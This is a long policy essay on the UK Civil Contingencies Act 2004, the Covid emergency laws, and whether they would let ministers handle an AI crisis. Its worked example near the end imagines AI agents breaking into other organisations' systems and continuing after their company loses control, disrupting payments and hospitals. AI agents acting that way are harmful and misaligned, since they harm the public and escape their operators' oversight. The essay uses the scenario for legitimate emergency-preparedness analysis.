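# The UK Civil Contingencies Act and Covid emergency powers as precedents for AI crises

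## How the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 works

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the United Kingdom's general law for emergencies. Part 1 obliges local public bodies and some companies to prepare for emergencies together. Part 2 allows the government, in an emergency, to make temporary laws called "emergency regulations" without a prior vote in Parliament. Since 2025, researchers and parliamentarians have been asking how Britain would govern through a severe incident involving artificial intelligence (AI). The Act is a natural starting point because it covers the whole country and almost any kind of disaster. The answer depends partly on what the Act permits and partly on the precedent set in the Covid-19 pandemic, when ministers did not use the Act's emergency powers and relied on other laws.

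Parliament passed the Act in November 2004, shortly after a period of fuel protests, severe floods and an outbreak of foot and mouth disease, which openDemocracy describes in *Covid inquiry hears how Welsh councils were shut out of emergency planning*. The Act repealed three older laws. Councils had planned under the Civil Defence Acts of 1939 and 1948, written for enemy attack, and ministers had drawn their emergency powers from the Emergency Powers Act 1920. Inter-war governments invoked the 1920 Act repeatedly, mainly against strikes, according to Paul Mason (2026) in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, a paper for the Strategy and Security Institute at the University of Exeter.

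### What counts as an emergency

Parts 1 and 2 of the Act define "emergency" separately, in sections 1 and 19, but the definitions are nearly identical. An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom.

Under section 19(2) of the Act, an event threatens human welfare only if it involves or may cause death, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption to communications, transport, health care or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The list for environmental damage is shorter and covers biological, chemical or radioactive contamination and the disruption or destruction of plant or animal life.

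Except for war and terrorism, the Act defines an emergency by its consequences, whatever the cause. A flood, a virus or a faulty software update could each qualify if it threatened serious damage of a listed kind, and the event may happen inside or outside the country. A mass leak of personal records, however grave, would count as a threat to human welfare only if it led to one of the listed harms. A Secretary of State can add a supply, system, facility or service to the list by order under section 19(4), but only after both Houses of Parliament have approved a draft.

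The two definitions differ in scale. Under Part 1, the damage need only threaten "a place" in the United Kingdom. Under Part 2, damage to human welfare or the environment must threaten the whole country, one of its four nations, or a region. A fire at a chemical works might therefore trigger local planning duties without meeting the requirements for emergency regulations.

### Part 1: the duty to prepare

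Part 1 applies to the bodies in Schedule 1, which the Act calls responders. As of July 2026, Category 1 responders include councils, chief officers of police, fire and ambulance services, hospital trusts, NHS England and the Environment Agency. Category 2 includes electricity, gas and water companies, telephone network operators, railways, airports, harbours and the Health and Safety Executive. No entry covers AI developers as such, or the data centres they use. Ministers can extend the lists by order under section 13, without a new Act. Oliver Dowden did so in February 2023, when the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (Amendment of List of Responders) Order 2023* added the Coal Authority and the Met Office, the national weather service, to Category 2.

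Category 1 responders have the full set of duties, most of them in section 2 of the Act. Each must assess the risk of emergencies, keep plans for continuing its own work during an emergency, and keep separate plans for preventing the emergency or limiting its effects. It must publish its assessments and plans where publication would help, and maintain arrangements to warn and advise the public. Councils must also advise businesses and voluntary organisations on how to keep going (section 4). The section 2 duties apply only to an emergency that would seriously obstruct the responder's work, or one it would want to act on but could not handle without redeploying or acquiring resources, so routine incidents are excluded.

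*The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (Contingency Planning) Regulations 2005* contain much of the practical detail. Every plan must provide for exercises and staff training (regulation 25) and include a procedure for deciding whether an emergency has occurred, specifying who makes that decision (regulation 24). Ministers may send responders an assessment of how likely a given emergency is and how much damage it would do, which responders must then adopt (regulation 14). Central government can therefore require all local responders to consider a new kind of risk without amending the Act.

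Category 2 responders must co-operate with Category 1 responders and give them the information they need for planning, but they have no duty under section 2 to assess risks or write plans of their own.

#### Local Resilience Forums

The 2005 Regulations also set minimum requirements for this co-operation. Under regulation 4, the responders in each police area in England and Wales must maintain a Local Resilience Forum (LRF), with London counting as a single area. All Category 1 and Category 2 responders with functions in the area are members, and the Category 1 members decide how the forum runs after consulting the others. The forum must hold a meeting at least once every six months and invite every member's chief officer to it. Category 1 responders must attend or send a representative so far as is reasonably practicable. A Category 2 responder has the same obligation only if all the Category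 1 responders invite it. Through the forum, the Category 1 members keep a shared community risk register (regulation 15) and send copies to neighbouring areas and, in England, to a minister. Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate arrangements.

The law requires responders to hold a local resilience forum (LRF), but the forum is "not a legal entity" and cannot direct its members, as the Cabinet Office explains in *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a call for views on how the Act is working. Each police force, council or utility makes its own decisions and remains answerable for its own duties. In an emergency, members work through strategic and tactical co-ordinating groups, usually led by the police or fire service. The council normally takes over for the recovery. Funding comes from members' own budgets, local agreements and limited central grants,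 so it varies from place to place.

The Cabinet Office acknowledges weaknesses in this model. LRFs were created in 2004, mainly to prepare for local, short-term incidents, but long emergencies that cross boundaries have become more frequent. Engagement varies because the system relies on voluntary co-operation. The forums follow police areas, which often differ from the areas that health bodies, councils and utilities cover, so some organisations have to sit on several forums. The call for views, open from July to October 2026, included a question about what difference a statutory footing for LRFs would make.

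#### What ministers can order

Part 1 gives ministers some power to command individual responders. Section 5 lets a minister make an order requiring a Category 1 responder to perform one of its functions to prevent an emergency, limit its effects or otherwise deal with it. The order can also require Category 2 responders to co-operate and supply information. If there is no time to make an order, section 7 lets the minister impose the same requirements by written direction. The minister must revoke the direction as soon as is reasonably practicable, and it lapses after 21 days regardless, although the minister may issue a new one. Scottish Ministers hold parallel powers over Scottish responders. If a responder fails to comply, a minister or another responder can take it to the High Court or, in Scotland, the Court of Session (section 10).

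These powers apply mainly to the bodies listed in Schedule 1. The government would ordinarily need Part 2 or a different statute to command anyone else.

Central government is largely outside Part 1. Schedule 1 lists a few ministerial functions, such as responding to maritime emergencies, but the wider national system has no statutory basis. Each risk in the government's national assessment has a lead department, whose Secretary of State answers to Parliament for it. The Cabinet Office says there has been "much debate" since 2004 about whether to bring these arrangements under the Act, and it has reopened the question in the current review.

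### Part 2: making emergency regulations

Emergency regulations normally take the form of an Order in Council, which the monarch makes on ministers' advice. If arranging one would cause serious delay, a senior minister (the Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or a Commissioner of the Treasury) can make the regulations alone under section 20. A delay is serious if it might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent or control that damage. The regulations must open with a statement that identifies the emergency and declares that the person making them is satisfied that each legal test is met, including compatibility with human rights. Ministers must consult the devolved administrations whose territory is affected, but section 29 lets them skip this step when time is short, and a failure to consult does not invalidate the regulations.

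#### The triple lock

Officials call the main tests the "triple lock". The usual shorthand for them is seriousness, necessity and geographical proportionality, while the Cabinet Office's 2026 wording is that there must be an emergency, that the provisions must be necessary and urgent, and that the regulations must be appropriate and proportionate. The statute spreads these requirements over two sections:

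- **Section 21** sets the conditions for acting at all. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. New provision must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it, and the need must be urgent.
- **Section 23** governs what the regulations contain. Each provision must be appropriate to that purpose and in due proportion to the aspect or effect it addresses. The regulations must also name the nations or regions in which they apply, so a minister cannot leave their reach undefined.

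The requirement that emergency regulations be necessary is looser than it sounds, because they can meet it even when another law covers the same subject. Section 21 of the Act treats them as necessary if relying on the other law would risk serious delay, if ministers could not establish whether it covers the case without the same risk, or if it "might be insufficiently effective". The person making the regulations also need only be "satisfied" that the Act's tests are met. A court would probably review whether that judgement was reasonable rather than decide the matter afresh.

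#### What the regulations may and may not contain

Once the tests are met, emergency regulations may make any provision that an Act of Parliament could make, or that the government could make under the royal prerogative, the remaining powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name. Section 22(3) gives examples. Regulations can provide for the seizure or destruction of property, with or without compensation. They can ban travel, gatherings or "other specified activities", require people to leave a place, or enable the deployment of the armed forces. They can give a minister or anyone else the power to issue orders, including spoken ones. They can also disapply or modify existing Acts.

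Under section 23, regulations may not impose military service or prohibit strikes and other industrial action. They also may not alter criminal procedure, or amend Part 2 of the 2004 Act or the Human Rights Act 1998.

Emergency regulations can create offences, but only for breaching the regulations, disobeying an order made under them or obstructing someone carrying them out. Only a magistrates' court, or a sheriff sitting without a jury in Scotland, can try these offences. The maximum penalty is three months in prison and a fine at level 5, the top of the standard scale for summary offences. That may deter an individual from breaking a curfew, but it is a much weaker threat to a large company deciding whether to obey a costly order, and ministers would have to rely on powers of seizure or direct control instead.

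#### Parliament's part

Parliament's control over emergency regulations begins soon after they are made. A senior minister must lay them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. They lapse after seven days, counting from the day of laying, unless both Houses pass resolutions approving them (section 27). Even with approval, they last at most 30 days, counting from the day they were made (section 26). Regulations made on 1 March and laid on 2 March would therefore end on 8 March without the approval of both Houses, or on 30 March with it. If Parliament is away and not due back within five days of the regulations being made, section 28 requires it to be recalled within that time.

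The two Houses acting together can also cancel or amend the regulations at any time. The power to amend is unusual, since Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation that ministers put before it.

Ministers can extend emergency powers beyond the 30-day limit because section 26(2) of the Act expressly allows them to make new regulations when the old ones lapse. The same tests and seven-day deadline apply each time. A government that kept its majority in the Commons and the consent of the Lords could keep renewing the regulations for months.

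#### The courts

Emergency regulations can amend an Act of Parliament, but section 30(2) classes them as subordinate legislation for the purposes of the Human Rights Act even when they do. A court can therefore generally strike them down if they breach human rights, whereas it can only declare that an Act of Parliament does so and must leave the Act in force.

The provision came from an amendment at the bill's committee stage. According to the debate record in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29*, the minister told members that it would ensure courts could strike the regulations down "in certain circumstances", and that remedies were a matter for the courts. Anyone making regulations must also have regard to the importance of keeping Parliament and the higher courts able to examine them (section 22(5)).

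### An unused power and its critics

The Cabinet Office confirmed in July 2026 that no government had ever made emergency regulations under Part 2. It explains that ministers prefer laws written for a particular sector, such as energy or water supply, because Parliament has already scrutinised them and the people who must apply or obey them know what they contain. It also warns planners at every level not to assume that emergency powers will be available.

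Mason cites a less flattering explanation from the legal scholar Clive Walker, who wrote in 2014 that politicians dislike admitting that a crisis may be beyond their control and are reluctant to submit to the Act's checks. The two explanations are compatible, because both give politicians a reason to prefer an existing law with fewer checks.

Mason argues that Part 2 would fail in a long and extreme crisis, such as war with a state of comparable strength. He calls the limits in section 23 "essential in peacetime" but finds them unworkable in such a war, when a government might want to introduce conscription and internment, create serious criminal offences and restrict strikes. Mason overstates two of the Act's checks. He says Parliament must renew regulations every seven days, but seven days is the deadline for approving them, and approved regulations can last up to 30 days. He also says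 that offences created by the regulations must be triable by jury, but section 23(4) limits them to courts that sit without one.

Defenders of the Act can reply that its powers are deliberately short-lived and subject to narrow tests. They can argue that a power to override almost any statute before Parliament has voted is tolerable because it ends within weeks and judges can strike down what ministers do with it. In its guidance, Ready Scotland, the Scottish Government's resilience service, similarly describes emergency powers as a "last resort safety net" with clear limits, and no substitute for planning and investment. The Cabinet Office also treats emergency regulations as a temporary solution at most.

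The reply is more convincing about the time limit than about what the regulations can contain. Because ministers can renew the regulations, the 30-day limit means that a government faces regular votes and some uncertainty, which is reasonable for powers of this size. But renewing the regulations does not remove the exclusions in section 23. If a crisis called for heavy penalties or changes to criminal procedure, ministers could not introduce them under Part 2 and would need a new Act. Mason accepts this. He proposes that the government draft its wartime powers now, work out which of them could be made under the 2004 Act, and put as many of the rest as possible before Parliament in its planned Defence Readiness Bill.

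## Covid: the powers that were used and how local forums fared

When Covid-19 reached Britain in early 2020, ministers used existing public health law and a new statute, the Coronavirus Act 2020, though they could have made emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act. They made England's lockdown rules under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 ("the Public Health Act 1984"). The Coronavirus Act dealt mainly with staffing, public services and financial support.

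### The laws of March 2020

On 5 February 2020 COBR, the government's crisis committee, decided to plan an emergency bill, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report on political decision-making in the pandemic. Officials already had a draft, a Pandemic Influenza Emergency Bill that grew out of Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for a flu pandemic. COBR assumed that the country would not need the new law before the end of March. But the government had to impose restrictions well before the expected peak of infections, so officials had to finish the bill in a hurry.

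The government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March. MPs first debated it on 23 March, and it became law on 25 March after three sitting days, one in the Commons and two in the Lords. The Act let retired doctors and nurses return to work quickly and let councils prioritise care for people with the most pressing needs. It contained powers to detain potentially infectious people, restrict events and close schools. It also let the Treasury issue the directions for the furlough scheme, which subsidised the wages of people whose employers had no work for them.

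Parliament attached several controls to the Act. Under a sunset clause, most of it would expire after two years. Ministers could extend that by six months, and could switch individual provisions off and on. They had to report to Parliament every two months and, as far as practicable, give the Commons a vote every six months on keeping the temporary provisions. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19* (2020) explains that this vote was "all or nothing", so MPs could remove one power only by voting down the rest. MPs voted to keep the Act in force in September 2020 and March 2021. The two years ran out at the end of 24 March 2022. The UK government's *14th Coronavirus Act report* (2022) records that ministers extended section 30, on inquests without juries, until a permanent law could replace it.

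Ministers locked down England under Part 2A of the Public Health Act 1984, which Parliament had added in 2008 after the SARS outbreak. The Coronavirus Act did not include a power to do this, even though MPs were debating the bill on the day the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, announced the first lockdown. Part 2A lets ministers make regulations to control the spread of infection, including limits on gatherings and travel. Both Houses must normally approve such restrictions in draft, but section 45R lets a minister skip that step by declaring that they consider the matter urgent. The regulations then take effect at once, and lapse after 28 days (not counting longer recesses) unless both Houses approve them.

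The first lockdown regulations came into force on 26 March 2020, but the Commons did not debate or approve them until 4 May. Under Part 2 of the 2004 Act, MPs would have had to return from their Easter recess to vote within days. By the time MPs debated the third set of amendments to the regulations, on 15 June, the fourth was already in force. The fourth never reached a vote, because ministers replaced the regulations first.

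### Why ministers did not use the 2004 Act

On 2 March 2020 COBR concluded that ministers could not use the Civil Contingencies Act in place of a new bill, because there was still time to legislate. Its members had a note from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit. Officials expected the peak in roughly eight weeks, which they thought was enough time to pass a bill. They therefore doubted that emergency regulations would meet the Act's test of urgency, and warned that a court might strike them down.

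Ministers later made much the same case in public. Michael Gove, the Minister for the Cabinet Office, told MPs that the Act was for a "bolt from the blue" and not for a developing threat. Lord Bethell, a health minister, called the Act a provision of last resort and said that the Public Health Act 1984 existed for exactly this purpose. Another minister, Edward Argar, said it was better to pass a full Act while Parliament was still sitting, because a recess was coming and nobody knew when Parliament would be able to meet again.

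Johnson also received private advice that the first use of "these very extreme powers" would "undoubtedly signal lack of grip", according to a briefing quoted by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The same briefing recorded that the Leader of the Commons, Jacob Rees-Mogg, would have preferred to use Part 2. But on 19 March Rees-Mogg told MPs that the Act would not have worked, because the government had known about the problem too early.

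The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee concluded that the decision not to use the Act appeared to be political rather than legally required. The Act's explanatory notes list an epidemic among the events that could qualify as an emergency, and its tests refer to existing legislation, not to whether Parliament would have time to pass something new. The committee also found it "troubling" that Penny Mordaunt, the Paymaster General, had cited the Act's safeguards, including its deadlines, Parliament's power to amend regulations and the courts' power to strike them down, as reasons to avoid it. The committee suggested that Part 2 of the Act could have served as a stop-gap while Parliament examined the Coronavirus Bill properly.

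A year later the House of Lords Constitution Committee reached a similar but more guarded view in *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021). It found that using Part 2, even temporarily, could have improved oversight, but would not have been a "panacea", since Part 2 grants much broader powers than the 1984 Act and Parliament would have had to examine regulations in rapid succession. Lord Sumption and Lady Hale, both former Supreme Court judges, told the committee that the 2004 Act's safeguards were preferable. In *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, the legal scholars Moosavian, Walker and Blick more harshly accuse the state of regressing to "panic mode" and fast-tracking a new law when it already had suitable ones. "Panic" is a little unfair to officials who had been preparing a bill since 2016, although Parliament had never seen their draft.

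The government's argument that Part 2 was unsuitable for a foreseen emergency is weak, because Part 2 covers an emergency that is "about to occur". Its argument that other law was available is stronger, and Sumption and Hale accepted that this might have been an obstacle to using Part 2. If the Public Health Act 1984 already allowed a lockdown, ministers would have struggled to show that they needed emergency regulations to impose one. But in March 2020 no court had decided whether the 1984 Act allowed a lockdown, and the 2004 Act lets ministers act when they cannot settle such a doubt without risking serious delay.

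Using a bill also had advantages. MPs could amend it, and did, for instance by requiring councils to consider a dead person's religious beliefs when arranging burials or cremations. Courts also cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. But these advantages did not extend to the lockdown, which was not in the bill. Officials had recommended a bill partly to secure scrutiny in advance, but the lockdown, the most intrusive measure of the pandemic, took effect without that scrutiny.

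Devolution complicated the choice further. The governments in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast are responsible for health, but UK ministers can use Part 2 without their consent. Johnson told the Inquiry that a single UK-wide approach would have been best. Mark Drakeford and Nicola Sturgeon, then first ministers of Wales and Scotland, replied that devolved governments understood local conditions better and had to answer to their own voters. The Inquiry did not decide whether Part 2 would have been better.

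### Dolan and the reach of the Public Health Act

The courts considered the doubt about the 1984 Act in *Dolan v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*. The claimants, led by the businessman Simon Dolan, argued that Parliament had not clearly authorised anything as sweeping as a national stay-at-home order, and that the regulations were unnecessary and disproportionate.

The High Court rejected the claim in July 2020, and the Court of Appeal rejected it on 1 December. According to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's summary, both courts held that the Act was concerned with general measures of this kind and provided for a pandemic like Covid-19. It was for the minister to judge urgency and proportionality. The Supreme Court refused permission to appeal.

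*Dolan* settled that the lockdowns in England were lawful. It probably also made Part 2 harder to use in another pandemic, because ministers can no longer cite uncertainty about the 1984 Act to justify emergency regulations. The ruling left in place the 1984 Act's weaker checks, under which Parliament cannot amend regulations and ministers decide how long they last.

### How the powers worked in practice

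By the end of the parliamentary session in spring 2021, the government had laid 425 Covid-related statutory instruments (the usual form of secondary legislation) before Parliament. According to the House of Lords Constitution Committee, 398 of them had become law before Parliament saw them, and only 25 needed Parliament's approval in advance. By 3 March 2022 the total for England was 582.

The figure of 398 exaggerates how far ministers departed from normal practice, because it includes routine instruments that usually take effect without a vote. A better measure is the number of instruments made under the "made affirmative" procedure, which brings instruments important enough to need a vote into force before the vote takes place. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry counts 118 of these among the 582, or about one in five. They included the lockdowns, and some were hard to justify as urgent. For example,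 the government began advising people to wear face coverings on 11 May 2020, but used the made affirmative procedure to make them compulsory on public transport five weeks later, and in shops and other indoor places in July.

Aileen McHarg, a professor of public law at Durham University, partly defended ministers for changing lockdown rules before Parliament had voted. She argued that the rules restricted people's rights, so ministers should lift them as soon as possible, and waiting for a vote would have delayed this. That is a good reason to relax rules without a prior vote, but not to impose new restrictions that way when ministers had been discussing them for weeks. In September 2020 the Speaker of the Commons accused the government of "total disregard for the House". Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, then promised to hold votes "wherever possible" before significant national measures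 took effect.

Speed also led to mistakes. The first lockdown regulations made it an offence to leave home without a reasonable excuse, but did not make clear whether someone who had gone out for food had to go straight back. Ministers corrected this almost four weeks later. They amended the rules on international travel 57 times. The National Police Chiefs' Council once received new legislation 16 minutes before it came into force.

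Ministers also failed to distinguish clearly between law and advice. On 23 March 2020 Johnson listed four reasons for leaving home, but the regulations made three days later allowed any reasonable excuse and gave a longer list of examples. In July Hancock said that people in parts of northern England were "banned" from meeting other households indoors from midnight, but the ban had no legal force until 5 August.

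The clearest evidence of harm comes from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) review of completed prosecutions under the Covid laws in England and Wales. The CPS's *Coronavirus review findings, March-August 2021* gives totals from March 2020 onwards. Police or prosecutors had brought the wrong charge in all 295 cases under the Coronavirus Act and in 445 of 2,098 cases (21%) under the public health regulations.

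The first 44 Coronavirus Act cases failed because the Act's powers of detention covered only potentially infectious people, and there was no evidence that the defendants were, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Police appear to have treated a narrow power as a general one. Under the regulations, early mistakes often involved applying Welsh rules in England or the reverse. The error rate was only 12 in 187 in that first review, but it rose as the rules multiplied. Gregor McGill, the CPS's director of legal services, told the Inquiry that there were so many versions of the regulations that people were charged under ones ministers had already replaced.

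Prosecutors or courts caught many of these errors, and the CPS recorded 240 of the 295 Coronavirus Act cases as withdrawn. But the review covered only completed prosecutions, so it would have missed mistakes in fixed penalty notices that police issued and people paid to avoid prosecution.

### Local Resilience Forums in the pandemic

Ministers avoided Part 2 but depended heavily on the local arrangements in Part 1. Local resilience forums (LRFs) distributed emergency supplies of protective equipment, planned extra mortuary space and helped organise support for people the government had told to shield at home.

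It is difficult to say how well they did this, partly because no one formally inspects the forums. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022) acknowledges that inspectors check some individual members but no one assesses a forum as a whole. The review drew mainly on opinions, gathered through 214 responses to a public call for evidence, workshops and 11 interviews with forum chairs. The responses included representatives of 33 of the 38 English forums. The review's conclusion that the Act had "broadly served responders well" therefore comes largely from people who worked in the system. The review also covered emergencies other than Covid, such as the Grenfell Tower fire.

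The same people had plenty of complaints:

- **Data.** Some local responders described a one-way relationship in which central government asked them for information but did not always share its own. Local partners also interpreted the rules on sharing information differently, which got in the way of joint work.
- **Funding.** Respondents said that reliance on members' budgets limited how much English forums could prepare. The government piloted additional core funding in 2020/21, during the pandemic, and later promised three more years of it from April 2022.
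- **Leadership.** Respondents called the chair's job "too big". Forums often depended on the chair's force of personality.

Central government also communicated poorly, sometimes leaving police forces only hours to prepare for new rules. Local Government Lawyer's *UK Government “misrepresented” the law and eluded parliamentary oversight* reports the Lords committee's "regret" at the strained relations between the government and parts of local government in England.

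It was not always clear who in central government was in charge. In March 2020 the government set up a daily Covid meeting and four ministerial committees alongside COBR, and by June it had replaced the four committees with two others. Newspapers reported that a "quad" of senior ministers was taking the main decisions. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee could not establish how these groups fitted together, and warned that parallel structures could lead to decisions being made without proper advice or discussion. Local responders would have found it at least as hard to know where to take a problem.

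The 2022 review proposed modest changes. Responders would have to publish an explanation of how they meet their duties, and to take account of national resilience standards that had been voluntary. Of the forums that responded, 93% wanted the Act to place duties on central government as well, but the Cabinet Office left that question to a later strategy. The review recommended no change to the emergency powers in Part 2, apart from abolishing the post of Regional Nominated Coordinator. The Act requires ministers to appoint one for each English region in which emergency regulations apply, although the regional government offices that would have supported them closed in 2010. If ministers had used Part 2 in 2020, they would have had to fill these posts during the crisis.

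### The Inquiry's recommendations and the government's response

The Covid Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, dealt with preparedness and was more critical than the Cabinet Office had been. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* first calls for all four governments to reduce the number of bodies responsible for preparing for "whole-system" emergencies, which affect every part of society and government at once. Each government would put a single ministerial committee in charge. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, considered the proposal for an independent statutory body to advise on the country's preparedness the most important of the ten.

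Ministers accepted much of the first Covid Inquiry report in January 2025 but avoided creating the body it recommended (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). Six months later, the Cabinet Office conceded in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2025) that the government "was not as prepared as it should have been" for Covid. The plan also described pilots in five areas to test stronger leadership and local accountability for local resilience forums.

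In its November 2025 report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that Parliament should normally approve substantial public health restrictions before they take effect. Where ministers cannot wait for approval, it said, the regulations should typically expire within two months, and ministers should report on their use of the powers every two months. The Inquiry also asked the government to review whether Part 2 could be used as a stop-gap until Parliament passes a more specific law, and whether the triple lock or the time limits need adjusting for that purpose. MPs had proposed a similar arrangement in 2020.

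In March 2026 the UK government responded differently to the two proposals. It said that sunset clauses and duties to report "can be useful", but that the government of the day would choose the parliamentary procedure. Ministers in a future pandemic could therefore use section 45R much as their predecessors did. The government went further on Part 2, agreeing to examine the Inquiry's questions in the review of the Act due by March 2027. This reopens a matter the Cabinet Office had treated as closed in 2022, when 77% of those who answered its question on the triple lock opposed any change. The government also undertook to revisit its guidance on when ministers can use Part 2, which officials had read in 2020 as a reason not to use it.

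## Whether existing law would cover an AI emergency, and the case for new powers

In 2020 ministers could do without Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 because they had a public health law that fitted the problem and several weeks to pass another. They might have neither in a severe AI incident, because Britain has no equivalent of the Public Health Act 1984 for AI, and faulty or malicious software can do damage across the country within hours. Such an incident would be close to the "bolt from the blue" that Michael Gove said the 2004 Act was for.

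### A worked example

In this hypothetical case, a US company runs AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) on servers in Britain and the United States. The agents start breaking into other organisations' systems. By mid-morning, card payments are failing across the UK, and hospitals in several regions cannot open patient records. The company has stopped the agents it can identify, but the attacks continue.

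This would almost certainly be an emergency under the Act, whose list of harms includes disruption to health services and to a supply of money. A lawyer might argue that a card failure interrupts payments and not the supply of money, but the disruption to hospitals would be enough on its own if patients were at serious risk. Ministers would not have to show whether a criminal had hijacked the agents or the agents had malfunctioned, which investigators might not know for weeks. It also would not matter that some of the servers were abroad.

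Necessity is harder to show, because ministers would have to consider what powers other laws already give them. Under Part 1 they could direct a hospital trust to carry out its functions and require a telephone network operator to co-operate, but AI companies, data centres and banks are not responders, so these powers would not apply to them. Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister, acting through the regulator Ofcom, suspend or restrict a communications provider's service on grounds of public safety or national security. Ministers might be able to use that power to cut off a provider, but not to make an AI company hand over its records. Since the 2004 Act lets ministers act where existing law might not be effective enough, they would have a strong case for necessity, and the urgency would be obvious.

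Emergency regulations could then require data centre operators to disconnect particular customers' machines, preserve their logs and admit investigators, and could allow police to seize equipment if the operators refused. The regulations could also require network operators to block traffic to and from listed addresses, including addresses abroad. The company could be required to halt its agents, cancel their passwords and access keys, and explain to officials how the system works. Each measure would have to be proportionate to the harm it addressed.

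Legally, a minister could sign all this within hours. Drafting would probably be the slowest part, since nobody has ever made regulations under Part 2 and the subject is highly technical. Even the first lockdown regulations, which dealt with the simpler matter of people leaving their homes, contained an error that ministers took almost four weeks to correct. A short set of regulations could get round the problem by letting a minister issue detailed orders later, by telephone if necessary. But that would give one person very wide discretion, so a court might examine the orders more closely.

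#### Where the orders could fail

The first difficulty is technical. Data centre operators often cannot see what customers run on the machines they rent, and an agent's traffic can look much like anyone else's. Blocking addresses does little if the agents have moved to machines they have broken into. Officials could order an operator to switch off the whole building, but that might also take down systems that hospitals need, which would be hard to defend as proportionate.

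Alex Sobel, an MP who has proposed a last-resort shutdown power, told the Commons in June 2026 that the UK lacks the "sovereign capability to pull the plug" on a dangerous AI cyber-attack, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). His claim overstates the gap in the law, because Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act is broad. It is more persuasive about practice, since an order to disconnect a system is of little use unless engineers know what to disconnect and have tried it before.

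Territory is a harder limit. Parliament can legislate for conduct abroad, and emergency regulations can generally do what an Act can, so ministers could try to issue an order to the US parent company. The company might argue that the regulations have no force outside the UK, because they must name the parts of the UK where they apply. Even if it lost that argument, British police could not enter a data centre in Virginia. The UK government would have to work through the company's British staff and property, or ask the US government for help.

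Penalties probably matter least here. The maximum prison term is three months, though fines at level 5 have had no upper limit in England and Wales since 2015. Any trial would come long after the crisis. A company whose AI agents were disabling hospitals would usually want to stop them anyway, and a company that had lost control of them could not obey, whatever the fine. Penalties would matter mainly if the company and ministers disagreed, for instance if ministers wanted it to suspend a profitable service and its managers thought the danger had passed.

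### A stolen model that has done no harm

Suppose instead that thieves copy the files of a model that could help people build biological weapons or attack power stations, but nobody has used it yet. The Act is much less certain to apply, although action may do the most good at this stage.

Ministers could argue that the theft is itself the emergency. The Act covers an event that "may cause" death or disruption, so the harm need not have begun. But the event must also threaten serious damage, and that would depend on who had the model, what they wanted and whether they could run it. The theft would not qualify simply because it threatened national security, since that part of the definition covers only war and terrorism, and espionage by a foreign state may be neither.

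Urgency would also be open to dispute. In March 2020, officials doubted that they could meet the urgency test when the peak of infections was about eight weeks away. If a model were stolen, there might be no predicted date for the harm. The better argument for urgency is that the model could be copied repeatedly, so a delay of days could make recovery impossible.

Even valid regulations might achieve little. They could ban British data centres from running the model, permit searches and require the developer to disclose the model's capabilities, but they could not recover a copy held overseas. They would also lapse after 30 days. Ministers could renew them, but might have to keep doing so for years because the stolen files could remain dangerous for that long.

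### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposals

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, made the fullest case for new powers in *Preparing for AI security incidents*. The report, by the centre's director of AI policy, Tommy Shaffer Shane, came out on 30 September 2025. An "AI security incident" here is a serious event involving AI, such as disruption to infrastructure or malicious use, that calls for a government response.

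The government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", the Centre argues, and present safeguards rely heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies. That quotation and the outline of the report come from Gevao, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. The Centre sets the government four objectives:

- **Anticipation:** obtain information about threats from the most advanced AI, so that officials can assess risks and plan for particular scenarios.
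- **Prevention:** make sure that government and companies manage known threats in proportion to the risk.
- **Preparation:** regularly test how the whole of society would respond, with leading AI companies taking part.
- **Response:** hold strong legal powers to direct fast action by AI companies during an acute incident.

The Centre modelled this framework on the UK's approach to biological security, and wants a published AI Security Strategy to match the existing Biological Security Strategy. The comparison is reasonable. An outbreak can be natural, accidental or deliberate, and much of the preparation is the same in each case. AI incidents also have varied causes and overlapping effects. The Centre's proposals are stronger in one respect, because an AI model, unlike a virus, has an operator that may still be able to switch it off. A power to direct that company could therefore be unusually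 effective.

The Centre also cites Covid as a reason to prepare for unlikely events with severe consequences. But Britain had rehearsed for influenza and drafted a bill before Covid, and the bill did not include a lockdown. An AI emergency law written around today's companies and data centres could likewise omit the measure that proves necessary.

By TIME's count, the report makes 34 proposals for the government's long-delayed AI bill. The table compares the main ones with what the 2004 Act already allows.

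| Proposal | Under the 2004 Act | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies provide information | Possible through emergency regulations; Part 1 reaches only listed responders | A power to demand it from AI companies before an emergency |
| Direct companies' actions in a crisis | Possible through emergency regulations | Orders that officials and companies have prepared in advance |
| Restrict access to AI models | Possible within the UK, for a limited time | A specific power, with its own conditions |
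| Make companies report serious incidents | No permanent duty on AI companies | A standing duty |
| Hold regular exercises | Category 1 responders must exercise their plans | Participation by AI companies |

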